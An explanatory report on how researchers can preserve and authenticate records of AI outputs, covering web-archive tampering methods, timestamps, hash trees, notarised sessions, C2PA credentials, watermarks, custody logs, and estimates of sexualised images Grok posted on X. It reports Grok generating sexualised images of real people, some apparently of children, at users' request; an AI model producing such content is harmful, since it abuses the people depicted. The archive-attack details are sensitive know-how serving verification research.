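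That attack worked because the replayed page was still loading something from the live web. If the archive had never captured one of a page's files, an attacker could also publish a malicious version at the file's original address and ask the Wayback Machine to save it. The replay software would then insert that version into the page as the nearest available copy. Other attacks relied on the archive serving everything from its own address. A browser normally prevents an embedded advertisement from rewriting the page around it if the two come from different sites. In an archive, both appear to come from the same site, so the browser allows the advertisement to rewrite the page.

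The Internet Archive responded by adding a Content Security Policy, which tells browsers not to load material from outside the archive. It also added a list, under "About this capture", of when each part of a page was captured. Rhizome's *Web Archives’ Photoshop Moment* credits the Archive with addressing all the weaknesses in the study. Lerner and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that the policy blocked many attacks that used the live web and that the Archive was still considering other defences.

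Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight web archives in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*. In seven, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, a website owner who prepared a page before anyone archived it could change what the snapshot displayed long after its capture.

One method relies on the archive returning the copy closest to the requested date. The owner's page contains a script that requests an archived file from the year 2050. The archive returns its newest copy, so the owner can change what the old page shows at any time by archiving a new version of that file. In another method, the script opens one of the archive's own error pages, which has no Content Security Policy, and uses it to load material from the live web. TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025) explains that such attacks don't modify the stored snapshot.

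The exception was archive.today, which removes all scripts from the pages it saves. It best resisted changes by website owners, but its operator later altered its snapshots, which is a good reason to save an important page in both kinds of archive. Perma.cc had patched its software by the end of April 2025. In mid-May, the Internet Archive told the researchers that it was still considering their findings.

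All eight archives were vulnerable to a simpler trick, in which a website recognises the archive's visit and sends it a different page. During the tests, the Wayback Machine's requests came from just 19 internet addresses, all on the Internet Archive's own network, which would make them easy to recognise. A snapshot of the substituted page would accurately record what the server sent to the archive, but not what users saw. The stored page might not reveal the difference, though a recording from a user's own browser could.

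For AI outputs, the company under scrutiny is usually best placed to carry out these attacks, because it controls the scripts on its pages. X could in principle add such scripts to its post pages, and OpenAI could add them to its share pages. Someone posting on X normally can't add a script. There is no public sign that either company has done this. An expert could also find a script planted for later use, because it would remain in the stored page.

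### The dispute over Joy-Ann Reid's blog

A 2018 dispute shows what archives can establish when someone says a snapshot contains forgeries. In December 2017, the MSNBC presenter Joy-Ann Reid apologised for homophobic comments on her old blog. When more posts surfaced the following April, she said an "unknown, external party" had manipulated the blog's material and added fabricated remarks, according to Talking Points Memo's *MSNBC Promotes Claim That Joy Reid’s Homophobic Blog Posts Result Of Hack*.

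Her lawyers had asked the Internet Archive in December to take down its copies of the blog. They said they did not know whether someone had inserted the posts on the original site or in the archive. The Archive's staff found no sign of tampering in its copies and declined to remove them.

If someone had altered the Archive's copies, copies held elsewhere should have lacked the disputed posts. Nelson, in *The Internet Archive Can’t Preserve the Web’s History by Itself*, found three of the posts in a Library of Congress snapshot dated 11 January 2006. The two institutions' copies came from the same capture, so they count as only one observation of the blog, but they were on separately run systems, and an intruder would have had to alter both. HuffPost also found disputed posts on archive.today, which uses different technology to capture and store pages, as DSHR's Blog points out.

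A hack of the original blog is harder to rule out, because an archive copies forged posts as faithfully as real ones. Nelson tested this possibility by comparing the time of the latest post on the page, 4:51 p.m., with the time of the capture, 5:17 p.m. Either the forgeries were already there at 4:51 and Reid left them up, although she sometimes posted more than ten times a day, or a hacker added and backdated them in the next 26 minutes. The hacker could not have known that a crawler was about to arrive, since the Wayback Machine had no Save Page Now feature until 2013. Something similar would have had to happen for every other disputed post over several years. Nelson considered such a hack unlikely but possible.

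Reid's lawyers argued that genuine posts would have attracted comments, while the disputed ones had none. But the blog displayed the number of comments with a script that treated missing data as zero, and the archive captured the script's data almost a month after the page. The replayed page was therefore misleading about the comments even if nobody had tampered with it.

The screenshots that began the dispute were less useful. Nelson could at first date only about 12 of the roughly 50 that circulated on Twitter. One screenshot placed the top of a post beside text from the middle, which made a real post look doctored.

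The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reports that a Daily Beast investigation found the evidence of hacking "fell apart under scrutiny". On 28 April, Reid said on air that she did not believe she had written the posts (Segarra, 2018, *Joy Reid Apologizes for Controversial Behavior*). She also said that security experts had been unable to prove that anyone had hacked the blog (Nelson).

The snapshots could not show who had written the words. As the personal blog Burningbird noted at the time, a capture shows only that a page existed at a certain moment. A snapshot of a Grok post likewise can't show whether the model or an xAI employee wrote it.

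The case also shows that a site can sometimes hide its old captures. In February 2018, someone added a robots.txt request to the live blog, and the Wayback Machine automatically withdrew its copies, even though the Internet Archive had announced ten months earlier that it would stop relying on such files. The Library of Congress ignored the request, so its copy stayed public.

### Fingerprints held by several archives

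Keeping copies in several archives also helps when one of them moves or closes. Four of the replay study's 17 archives moved during the 14 months. The National Library of Ireland's collection went from europarchive.org to internetmemory.org and then became inaccessible, until the researchers found it by hand at Archive-It. archive.today may not last either. Its creator described it in 2021 as "doomed to die at any moment", according to a TechSpot report quoted by Pixel Envy. Anyone citing a snapshot should therefore give the original web address and the capture time as well as the archive's link, which may be only a short code.

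Break-ins are another risk. Kirchner and colleagues note that in October 2024 attackers stole the login details of 31 million Internet Archive users and defaced the site's home page. They don't mention any damage to snapshots, but readers could rule it out more easily if someone outside the Archive held the hashes.

Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019), in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, proposed a way to check whether an archived page has changed. Someone saves a page in an archive, then downloads the snapshot's original HTML and computes a hash. They put the hash in a small file called a manifest, publish it at a web address that contains the manifest's hash, and save it in several other archives. Anyone can later hash the snapshot again and compare the result with the manifests. To hide a change, an intruder would have to alter the snapshot and every independent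 copy of its manifest. A manifest in the same archive as the snapshot does not count as independent.

The researchers tried this with 1,000 Wayback Machine snapshots. They made three manifests for each snapshot and saved each manifest in four archives, for a total of 12,000 archived copies. A manifest was about 2% of the size of the snapshot's content, but saving them was slow. WebCite took 36 times as long as archive.today and flagged the team's internet address as suspicious after 100 requests. Perma.cc allowed ten free captures a month, so the team needed a higher limit.

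Bundling 100 manifests into one file reduced the number of requests and made checking about four and a half times faster. Each bundle contained the hash of the one before, so changing an old bundle would break the chain. But a user has to search the bundles, or build an index, to find one page.

The method covers only a page's main HTML file, so it would miss a changed image, or a whole chatbot conversation if the page loaded the text separately. It also cannot detect changes made before someone computes the first hash, so it could not have shown whether a hacker had added posts to Reid's blog before the capture. One of the four archives was archive.today, but its operator could not have secretly rewritten a manifest, because the altered manifest would no longer match the hash in its address or the copies elsewhere.

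In 2023, the replay study still described this and similar projects as proofs of concept without widespread use. A researcher with one important page can manage without the full system by saving the page in two archives, hashing the original HTML and sending the hash to several people, or getting a trusted timestamp for it.

### Wayback Machine captures in US courts

US courts admit Wayback Machine captures but generally expect someone to vouch for them. Under the federal rules of evidence, the party offering a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what that party claims. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York approved the use of captures after the Internet Archive's office manager explained how the archive works and compared the exhibits with its records.

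Another appeals court reached a different result in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), where no such witness had vouched for the page. It held that the trial judge should not simply have accepted an archived page as accurate, because a private archive's accuracy can reasonably be questioned.

The Internet Archive provides a standard affidavit so that its staff need not testify in every case. In it, the Archive describes how the Wayback Machine collects pages, explains the date in the web address, and states that the attached printouts are true copies of its records. It also warns that the images on a page may have a different capture date from the text. Whether an archived page legally counts as a duplicate of the original was unsettled, according to a review of court decisions cited by Aturban and colleagues.

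The affidavit does not cover who wrote a page, whether its contents are true, or whether an ordinary visitor would have seen it in the same form. For a deleted Grok reply, it would support a claim that the archive recorded those words from X's website at the stated time. To prove that the model generated them, a party would need other evidence, such as xAI's logs or testimony from its staff.

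## How can a record be sealed so that outsiders can verify it later?

The Internet Archive can vouch for its own snapshots, but when a researcher records an AI output on their own computer, no outside party witnesses the capture. The researcher can seal the record by adding proof, around the time of capture, that outsiders can check later. Each kind of seal rules out only some accusations, so a researcher usually needs more than one.

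Suppose a public page on a company's website shows its chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller. A researcher records the page as a WARC file at 14:02 UTC. The company deletes the page at 16:30 and calls the record fake a week later.

### Hashes and timestamps

The company might claim that the researcher edited the file after capturing it. A hash computed at the time of capture can show that the file hasn't changed, but only if someone else has held a copy of the hash since then. Otherwise, the researcher could have edited the file and computed a new hash to match. The researcher should hash the stored web archive (WARC) file rather than a page replayed from it, because a replayed page often gives a different hash each time.

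The company can then say that the researcher made up the page after 16:30 and hashed that. To refute this, the researcher needs a trusted timestamp, a third party's proof that the file existed by a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines the standard method, usually known as RFC 3161, which relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to make signatures, and anyone can check them with the signer's public key. In practice, nobody can forge a valid signature without the private key.

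The researcher's software sends the record's hash to a timestamp authority. The authority adds the time in UTC, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result:

**timestamp = hash of the record + time + the authority's signature on both**

The timestamping authority never receives the record, so it can't judge whether its contents are real. The timestamp is precise to at least a second and may include a margin of error. Anyone who later has the record can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the timestamp gives 14:03:20, the record existed by then, more than two hours before the deletion.

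A dishonest authority could backdate a timestamp, and Meneghetti et al. point out that simple timestamping schemes put all the trust in the authority. To guard against this, the researcher can get timestamps from two unrelated authorities or use OpenTimestamps, a free service that records hashes in Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger copied on computers around the world. Changing an old entry in the ledger would take an enormous amount of computation.

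Bitcoin block times are imprecise, though. Peter Todd, who created OpenTimestamps, estimates that they are very likely accurate to within two or three hours. A block stamped 15:00 may therefore date from 17:00, after the deletion. The researcher can use both methods on the same hash, relying on RFC 3161 for the exact time and on Bitcoin as a check that no single authority controls.

OpenTimestamps returns a provisional proof in about a second, but Bitcoin takes a few hours to confirm it. Until then, the proof depends on the service's "calendar" servers to add the hash to the blockchain and keep the full proof available. The researcher should download the completed proof once it is ready, because anyone can check it even if those servers have shut down.

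A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time, so the company can still say that the researcher forged the page before 14:03. Todd gives the example of a dispute over what a colleague wrote in an online chat. Someone who foresaw the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the chat and later revealed the more useful one. The timestamp on the page still means that a forger would have had to act before the deletion drew attention to it, while anyone could have compared the forgery with the live version.

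### Hash trees

A researcher who records thousands of pages can cover them all with one timestamp by arranging their hashes in a Merkle tree (or hash tree). Suppose there are eight pages, with hashes A to H. Software joins A to B and hashes the pair to get AB, then does the same to get CD, EF and GH. It pairs and hashes these to get ABCD and EFGH, then hashes those two together to get a single hash called the root, which is the only one the researcher timestamps.

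To prove later that the third capture was in the tree, the researcher provides the capture and the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The checker hashes the capture to get C, then combines it with D to get CD, with AB to get ABCD, and finally with EFGH. If the result matches the timestamped root, the capture was in the tree. Any change to the capture would give a different root, and nobody can add a ninth capture to the tree afterwards.

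Each extra level doubles the number of captures but adds only one hash to the proof:

**extra hashes per proof = log₂(number of captures), rounded up**

In a tree of 1,048,576 captures, each proof needs 20 extra hashes. With the common SHA-256 method, these take 640 bytes, at 32 bytes per hash. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that in a simple chain, where each hash depends on the one before, the proof can grow in proportion to the number of entries.

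In Todd's example, timestamping 10,000 files would take one Bitcoin transaction and add 14 hashes to each proof. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, he used the same method on the Internet Archive's 750 million files, which would take about 30 hashes per proof in a balanced tree. That timestamp can reveal later changes to those files but doesn't cover anything the Archive has added since.

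Hash trees also let a researcher publish one capture and its proof while keeping the others private, because the proof contains only their hashes. A newsroom could timestamp a day's recordings of private chats and decide months later which to release.

### Signed capture files

Neither a hash nor a timestamp identifies who made the recording. If several people have handled the researcher's file, the company may say that an unknown person created it. A digital signature can connect the file to a particular person or institution.

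*WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) describes how to sign a WACZ file, a package that holds WARC files, an index, and a list with a hash for every file in the package. The signer hashes the list and signs that hash, so one signature covers the whole package. A reader who has downloaded only part of a large package can still check that part against the hashes in the index.

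The ArchiveWeb.page browser extension uses an anonymous signature, which comes with a public key but no name. The signature shows that whoever held the matching private key signed the file. The researcher has to publish the public key somewhere else, preferably before any dispute, to show that it is theirs.

An institution can also sign the file with the key behind its website's security certificate, and a timestamp authority then signs that signature. A checker can confirm that the institution's signature is tied to, for example, a university's web domain. The capture time stated in the file must also be within 10 minutes of the timestamp. A file that gives 14:02 as its capture time passes with a 14:05 timestamp but fails with a 14:40 one, even if it clearly existed before the deletion. The timestamp also keeps the signature useful after the certificate expires, because it shows that the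 institution signed while the certificate was valid.

The timestamp on such a signature shows when the signature existed. The capture time is still the signer's statement, although Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes these signatures as establishing when the capture occurred. The 10-minute rule prevents a signer from claiming that a newly signed file is months old, but a forger can still make and sign a false page within 10 minutes.

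Kreymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires trusting whoever made the recording, so the company can still accuse the researcher of forgery. An institution can reduce this problem by running the browser on its own server, so the researcher supplies only a web address and never handles the file before it is signed.

### A second witness

A useful second witness opens the page independently and records it before the company deletes it. A colleague who only signs the researcher's file adds little, because they can vouch only for having received it. The researcher might phone someone at another university at 14:10, then submit the page's address to the Wayback Machine. If the researcher's recording, the witness's recording and the archived copy all contain the same advice about painkillers, the company has to argue that several people conspired, or that someone compromised an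 archive as well.

Each witness should use their own computer and seal their own files. Small differences between the recordings are normal, because a page can change within minutes. For a private chat, the user has to either reload the chat while the witness watches or give the witness a share link.

### Notarised sessions

An ordinary recording of a web page can't prove that the company's server sent the page, even if the recording includes all the encrypted traffic. This is because of how TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses, authenticates messages. When a connection starts, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the server and browser agree on secret keys that they both hold. The server uses one of these keys to compute a code for each message, and the browser uses the same key to check that nobody altered the message on the way. The person recording the page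 therefore has the key needed to alter a message and compute a valid code for it.

This protects the researcher from strangers but gives outsiders no proof. The researcher's computer holds the key too, so the researcher could write any message and compute a valid code for it, as TLSNotary, a project that tries to close this gap, explains in its FAQ. Its solution is to bring in a third party, called a notary, so that the researcher never holds the whole key. *VET Your Agent* (2025) sets out the process in four steps:

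1. The researcher's software connects to the company's server jointly with the notary, and neither can complete the session without the other.
2. The two exchange data with the server using multi-party computation, a technique that lets them calculate a shared result without revealing their own secrets. Only the researcher can read the page.
3. The notary signs a commitment, which fixes the content of the session without revealing it.
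4. The researcher shows all or part of the session to a checker, who compares it with the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

If the researcher reloads the page this way at 14:15, they can show that the company's server sent the dangerous advice. The company can't dismiss this evidence by claiming the researcher changed the text in their browser. The method works without the company's cooperation, because its server handles the connection like any other.

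The TLSNotary FAQ says the protocol has no trust assumptions. This applies to a sceptic who takes part in the session and so needn't trust anyone else. But the company's denial comes a week after the deletion, when nobody can start a new session, so anyone checking the record then has to rely on the notary. TLSNotary's introduction says people will accept a notary's signature only if they trust the notary. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, warns that a notary who colludes with the user can certify false content. Using several notaries makes this harder.

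The researcher can redact parts of the session, such as their name or login details. They could also hide the earlier instructions that produced a staged output, so a checker should ask what is missing. Like an archive's snapshot, a notarised page doesn't show who wrote the words.

The method uses a lot of data. The TLSNotary FAQ gave this estimate of how much the researcher's computer has to upload, based on an upgrade planned for 2025:

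**upload = 25 MB + 10 MB per KB sent to the server + 40 KB per KB received**

Notarising a 1 KB request with a 100 KB response would take about 39 MB of data. Each kilobyte sent adds 250 times as much traffic as each kilobyte received, so a 20 KB prompt would add 200 MB. Notarising a saved conversation as it reloads therefore uses much less data than notarising a long prompt as it is sent. An alternative "proxy mode" also uses far less data. The notary passes along the encrypted traffic and later checks a mathematical proof from the researcher, but checkers have to make an extra assumption about the security of the network.

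TLSNotary works only with version 1.2 of TLS, so a company could block notarised sessions by switching that version off, possibly for unrelated security reasons. As of May 2026, *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops the software, listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a production-ready release as planned for the second half of the year. The developers withdrew older versions, including PageSigner, because of a security flaw, so anyone checking an old proof should find out which version produced it.

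### C2PA content credentials

Content credentials are signed metadata that some tools attach to files. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose current specification appears to be version 2.3 of *Content Credentials* (2026). Unlike the seals above, they usually come from the maker of the tool that produced the file.

An image generator can attach a record called a manifest to a picture it creates. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which tool created it and what edits followed. One assertion, the "hard binding", normally contains a hash of the picture's content. The tool lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim. For an image from ChatGPT, the signer is OpenAI, not the user.

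C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, so a valid signature from an unknown signer proves little. C2PA's conformance program includes lists of trusted signers and timestamp authorities, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). With a trusted timestamp, a checker can still verify a signature after the signer's certificate has expired.

If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the signed hash. But they can also remove the manifest, which leaves an ordinary picture with nothing to check. This often happens by accident. OpenAI notes that the metadata can disappear when people upload, download, convert, resize or screenshot a file, so a missing manifest is not evidence of forgery.

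A researcher who finds a harmful AI image should download the original file before the company deletes it, because a screenshot won't include the company's signature. Anyone can check that signature later without the company's help. A valid signature would be strong evidence that the company's tool produced the image, though the signed metadata may not include the prompt.

Credentials are much less useful for the painkiller page, which contains only text. A camera or screenshot tool that supports C2PA could sign a picture of the page at 14:02. The signature would show that the tool made the picture and that nobody has changed it since. It would not show that the text on the page was genuine, because the signature would be equally valid if the researcher had first typed false text into the page in their browser.

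### Which providers mark their outputs?

As of late 2026, several large AI providers sign their files, hide watermarks in their outputs, or do both. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's watermarking system for images, video, audio and text, whose marks are supposed to remain detectable after cropping, compression and screenshots. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that Google fully released its detector for images and videos on 7 October and that the detector would soon work with Apple's models.

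Images made with ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's API carry both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to an OpenAI page that checks for these marks, but the page doesn't accept text.

Text marking is newer and exists mainly because of the EU's AI Act. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic marks text worldwide from Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August 2026, and adds digital signatures to generated media files. Users can't turn the marks off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Australian magazine Information Age reports that Anthropic also plans to add the watermark to earlier models.

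OpenAI announced in October that it will watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let developers who use its API opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the mark. Researchers will get access to detection first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Google already uses SynthID on Gemini's text, according to the think tank CEPA. Information Age also names Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. It doesn't mention xAI, but its list may be incomplete.

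If the painkiller advice came from a watermarked model, a detector might show that the model produced the words, even in a screenshot. But Axios points out that Claude may also mark human-written text that it only tidies up or translates. A forger could write the dangerous advice, have the chatbot format it, and paste the marked text into a fake page. A positive result also would not show when the text appeared.

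Another weakness of watermarks is that the AI company usually runs the detector. Anyone can check a C2PA signature with a public key, but anyone who tests for a watermark on OpenAI's website has to trust OpenAI's result about its own output. A researcher who gets a positive result should also record the results page.

### Why companies don't sign chatbot text

A company could settle most disputes by digitally signing each chatbot answer together with the question and the time. A user who kept the signed text could then prove what the chatbot wrote, even if the company had deleted its own records. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy (2016), in *Posting with credibility in Micro-blogging systems using Digital Signatures and Watermarks*, proposed something similar for tweets, to expose fake tweets and authors who disown real ones.

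In one scheme that researchers proposed for verifying tweets, software hashes the tweet and signs the hash with the author's private key. The resulting code appears beside the tweet, and any reader can use the author's public key to check that the code matches the words. A fuller version also covers the time and any attached picture, so that a forger can't combine the text of one genuine tweet with the picture from another. Users have to give their private key to a trusted third party, which could then sign tweets in their name. The researchers say the signing software could run on the user's own computer instead.

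Posts on X don't carry such codes. If Grok's posts had carried them in July 2025, anyone with the text and code of a deleted reply could have proved that it was real. If the chatbot and xAI's staff had used separate keys, readers could also have distinguished the model's posts from the company's notices.

There are newer designs for chatbots. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that a provider's API return signed hashes of both the request and the answer. Chatbots often send an answer in small pieces, so the software hashes the pieces in order:

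**chain after piece n = hash(chain after piece n − 1, joined to the hash of piece n)**

Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. The signature can also cover the whole request, so that a user can't omit an instruction they sent without breaking the match. A seal added by an outsider can't expose a staged output in this way. But Guan stresses that the signature doesn't show whether the provider added a hidden prompt or which exact model it used.

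Xing and colleagues designed their system for whole chat accounts. Users regenerate answers, edit old prompts and delete conversations, so a single list of messages doesn't capture what happened. The system puts each version of a conversation in a hash tree, and the user and the provider both sign the root. If the user deletes a conversation, the tree keeps a fingerprint of its earlier state. In a test with 21 KB of text, the security data added only 0.9% to the space used, and the main operations took at most a few milliseconds.

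These figures come from a prototype, but they suggest that cost is not the main obstacle. Some companies also already have part of what is needed. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google sign blocks of their models' internal reasoning so that their own systems can recognise the blocks when a developer sends them back. Outsiders can't use these signatures to prove where the text came from. The study examined documentation from May 2026 and found that none of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Amazon provided a certificate for each output that outsiders could verify.

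A company that expects lawsuits has little to gain from offering signed answers, because they would give users evidence that it can't easily deny. Chat records are already important in court. Xing and colleagues cite *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the plaintiffs submitted full conversations as evidence that the products were defective. In such cases, proving that the records are authentic depends on seized devices, on the assumption that nobody altered the company's logs, or on someone's admission. There is no public evidence that a company has rejected signing because of lawsuits.

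Signing could help companies rebut fake outputs. If Google had signed its AI Overviews, it could have answered the fake screenshots of 2024 by pointing out that they had no valid signature. This would work only if the company signed every answer and users routinely kept the signatures. If the company could choose which answers to sign, it could later disown the rest.

Users could also reasonably object to signing, because they can no longer plausibly deny a private chat if someone leaks a signed copy. A company could reduce this risk by signing only when a user asks, but then the answers that nobody thought to save would have no signature.

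### Notes, copies and custody

Even a well-sealed file is hard to interpret without notes on how the researcher made it. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations that the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley first released in 2020, lists what to collect. For the painkiller page, this would include the web address, the page's source code, a full-page image with the date and time, any embedded media and metadata, and the surrounding context. The researcher should also record who captured the page, which computer and internet address they used, and the file's hash.

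Under the protocol, the researcher stores the original file unchanged as the evidentiary copy and does any cropping, translating or highlighting on a working copy. If a newspaper blacks out a user's name before publishing, comparing the published version with the original can show that nothing else changed.

ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on handling digital evidence, adds rules for custody. Each item gets a unique identifier, and a log records who accessed it, when, where and why, along with the reason for any unavoidable change. Investigators should also use methods that others can repeat. After 16:30, nobody can repeat the capture of the painkiller page, only the checks on the file, which makes the notes from the original capture more important.

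The researcher's log might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Opened the page in a fresh browser profile, started recording, reloaded the page and scrolled to the end |
| 14:03 | Saved the file as item 001, computed its hash and obtained an RFC 3161 timestamp |
| 14:08 | Copied item 001 to two drives, checked both hashes and put one drive in a locked cabinet |
| 14:10 | Phoned a colleague at another university, who made their own recording |
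| 14:15 | Reloaded the page through a notary and saved the signed session as item 002 |
| 16:41 | Found that the page returned a "not found" error and recorded the error page as item 003 |

The last entry is easy to forget, but it shows that the page was gone by 16:41. Together with the 14:15 session, it narrows the deletion to a window of less than two and a half hours.

It is best to hash and timestamp the log at the end of each day, because a researcher who writes it a week later may misremember the times. A dishonest researcher could still invent entries, but they would have to agree with the timestamps, the notary's signature and the colleague's recording, none of which the researcher controls.

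### Certified records in US courts

Two US federal rules of evidence, in force since December 2017, let a party authenticate digital records without calling a technician to testify. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, which they normally check by comparing hashes.

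In the example, a technician could use Rule 902(13) to certify the recording of the page and Rule 902(14) to certify that the file given to the court matches the one on the researcher's drive. The certificate must contain enough detail that it would suffice as live testimony. The other side must receive written notice and a fair chance to inspect and challenge the record.

Certification shows only that a record is what its owner says it is. The official committee note to Rule 902(13) gives the example of a defamation case over a web page, in which the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there even if a certificate establishes that the page is authentic. The chatbot company could likewise accept that the recording of the painkiller page is authentic but argue that a user, not the model, wrote the advice.

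### What each method proves

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Must the company cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash held by someone else | Nobody has changed the file since they received the hash | Whether the file was false from the start | No |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The file existed by a stated second, if the authority is honest | Whether the page was real | No |
| OpenTimestamps | The file existed by a certain time, give or take a few hours | Whether the page was real, and the exact time | No |
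| Signed WACZ file | A particular key holder or web domain vouched for the capture | Whether the person recording it forged the page | No |
| Independent second recording | Someone else received the same content | Collusion, and who wrote the words | No, but the page must still be up |
| Notarised session | The company's server sent the data, if the notary is honest | Who wrote the words, and anything the user redacted | No, but the company can block it |
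| C2PA credentials from the AI provider | The provider's tool produced this file | The prompt, and any file that has lost its metadata | Yes, when it creates the file |
| C2PA credentials from a camera or screenshot tool | The tool made this picture, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the page in the picture was real | No |
| Text watermark | The model probably produced these words | The prompt, the time, and whether a person wrote the original text | Yes, and usually for detection too |
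| Provider-signed answer | The provider confirmed this answer to this request | Hidden prompts, and whether the answer is true | Yes |
| Capture notes and custody log | How the researcher made the record and who has handled it | Whether the entries are honest | No |
| Certificate under Rule 902(13) or 902(14) | A qualified person vouches for the recording process or the copy | Who wrote the words, and other legal objections | No |

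## How can researchers get a complete record and not only the striking examples?

A well-sealed recording can prove that an AI system produced a harmful output, but not how often it did so. To find out, a researcher needs either all the outputs from the period or a fair sample and the total number of outputs. Viral screenshots are neither a complete record nor a fair sample. Some of the most thorough public attempts to count harmful outputs concern the sexualised images that Grok posted on X around the turn of 2026.

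### Grok's image editing on X

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit images on the platform with Grok in one click. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the Grok account posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ) and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing.

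*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate, gave the larger of two estimates published on 22 January. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool flagged 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. To find children, the researchers used an AI-assisted process and then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They counted 101 such images.

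They scaled these counts up to all of Grok's images:

**estimated total = (count in sample ÷ sample size) × number of images Grok produced**

Sexualised images of children made up 101 of 20,000 images, or about 0.5%, which scales up to roughly 23,300 images. The same calculation for all sexualised images gives about 3 million, or 190 a minute.

The other estimate, by Conger and colleagues at The New York Times, used 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. The journalists used one AI model to identify images containing women and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women. That share of 4.4 million images posted between 31 December and 8 January is 1.8 million.

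Both groups needed to know how many images Grok had posted to produce a total. The newspaper's figure came from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. CCDH's figure is about 200,000 higher and covers two more days, 29 and 30 December. Tweet Binder counted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December, and use of the new feature was growing, so 200,000 in the last two days is plausible. The two figures are therefore consistent, though they would share any error if both came from the same supplier.

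X could give exact numbers. Democrats on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee demanded that Musk tell them by 5 March 2026 how many images the editing feature had created and how many X had removed for breaking its rules.

### How accurate are the estimates?

A random sample can contain unusually many or unusually few harmful images by chance. The standard formula for this sampling error, where p is the share found and n is the sample size, is:

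**95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

The estimate for images of children is 0.5%, plus or minus about 0.1 percentage points, so the total could be between about 18,800 and 27,900. The estimate for all sexualised images is 3 million, plus or minus only about 31,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool could matter much more. CCDH gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, and recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags:

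**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

A tool with perfect recall and 90.5% precision scores 95%, as does one with perfect precision and 90.5% recall. The sample would contain about 11,800 sexualised images in the first case and about 14,400 in the second. The total for X could therefore be from 2.7 to 3.3 million, a range about ten times as wide as the range from sampling error. Even this range assumes that the tool performed as well on the sample as it did when the researchers measured its score.

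The count of images showing children could be too low or too high. If the AI-assisted process missed a child, the human reviewers probably never saw the image. CCDH also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which may have kept some of the worst images out of the count. Some of the counted images may show adults, because nobody can be certain of the age of a person in a generated picture. The estimate also doesn't give the number of children depicted, since users could make many images of the same child.

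A third study helps explain why the two main estimates differ. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, used 20,000 images collected on 2 January from Grok's posts of the previous eight days, without filtering by content. A Google model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of these showed people who looked like women. Multiplying these gives about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. Much of the gap between 41% and 65% may therefore exist because the newspaper counted only women, though the studies also used different dates and definitions.

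The figures for children agree less well. Among the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, Bouchaud found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, while CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of the same size. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this threefold difference. Bouchaud's sample ended on 1 January, before most of the surge, and it was not described as random.

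Other counts from the same weeks appear even less consistent because they measured different things. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports an analysis by researcher Genevieve Oh, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes one by the AI detection company Copyleaks.

| Source | What it counted | When Grok posted the images | Result |
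|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 29 December to 8 January | 65% of images, or 190 a minute |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41% of images, or about 140 a minute |
| Bouchaud | People in minimal attire | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 24 hours in early January | About 110 a minute |
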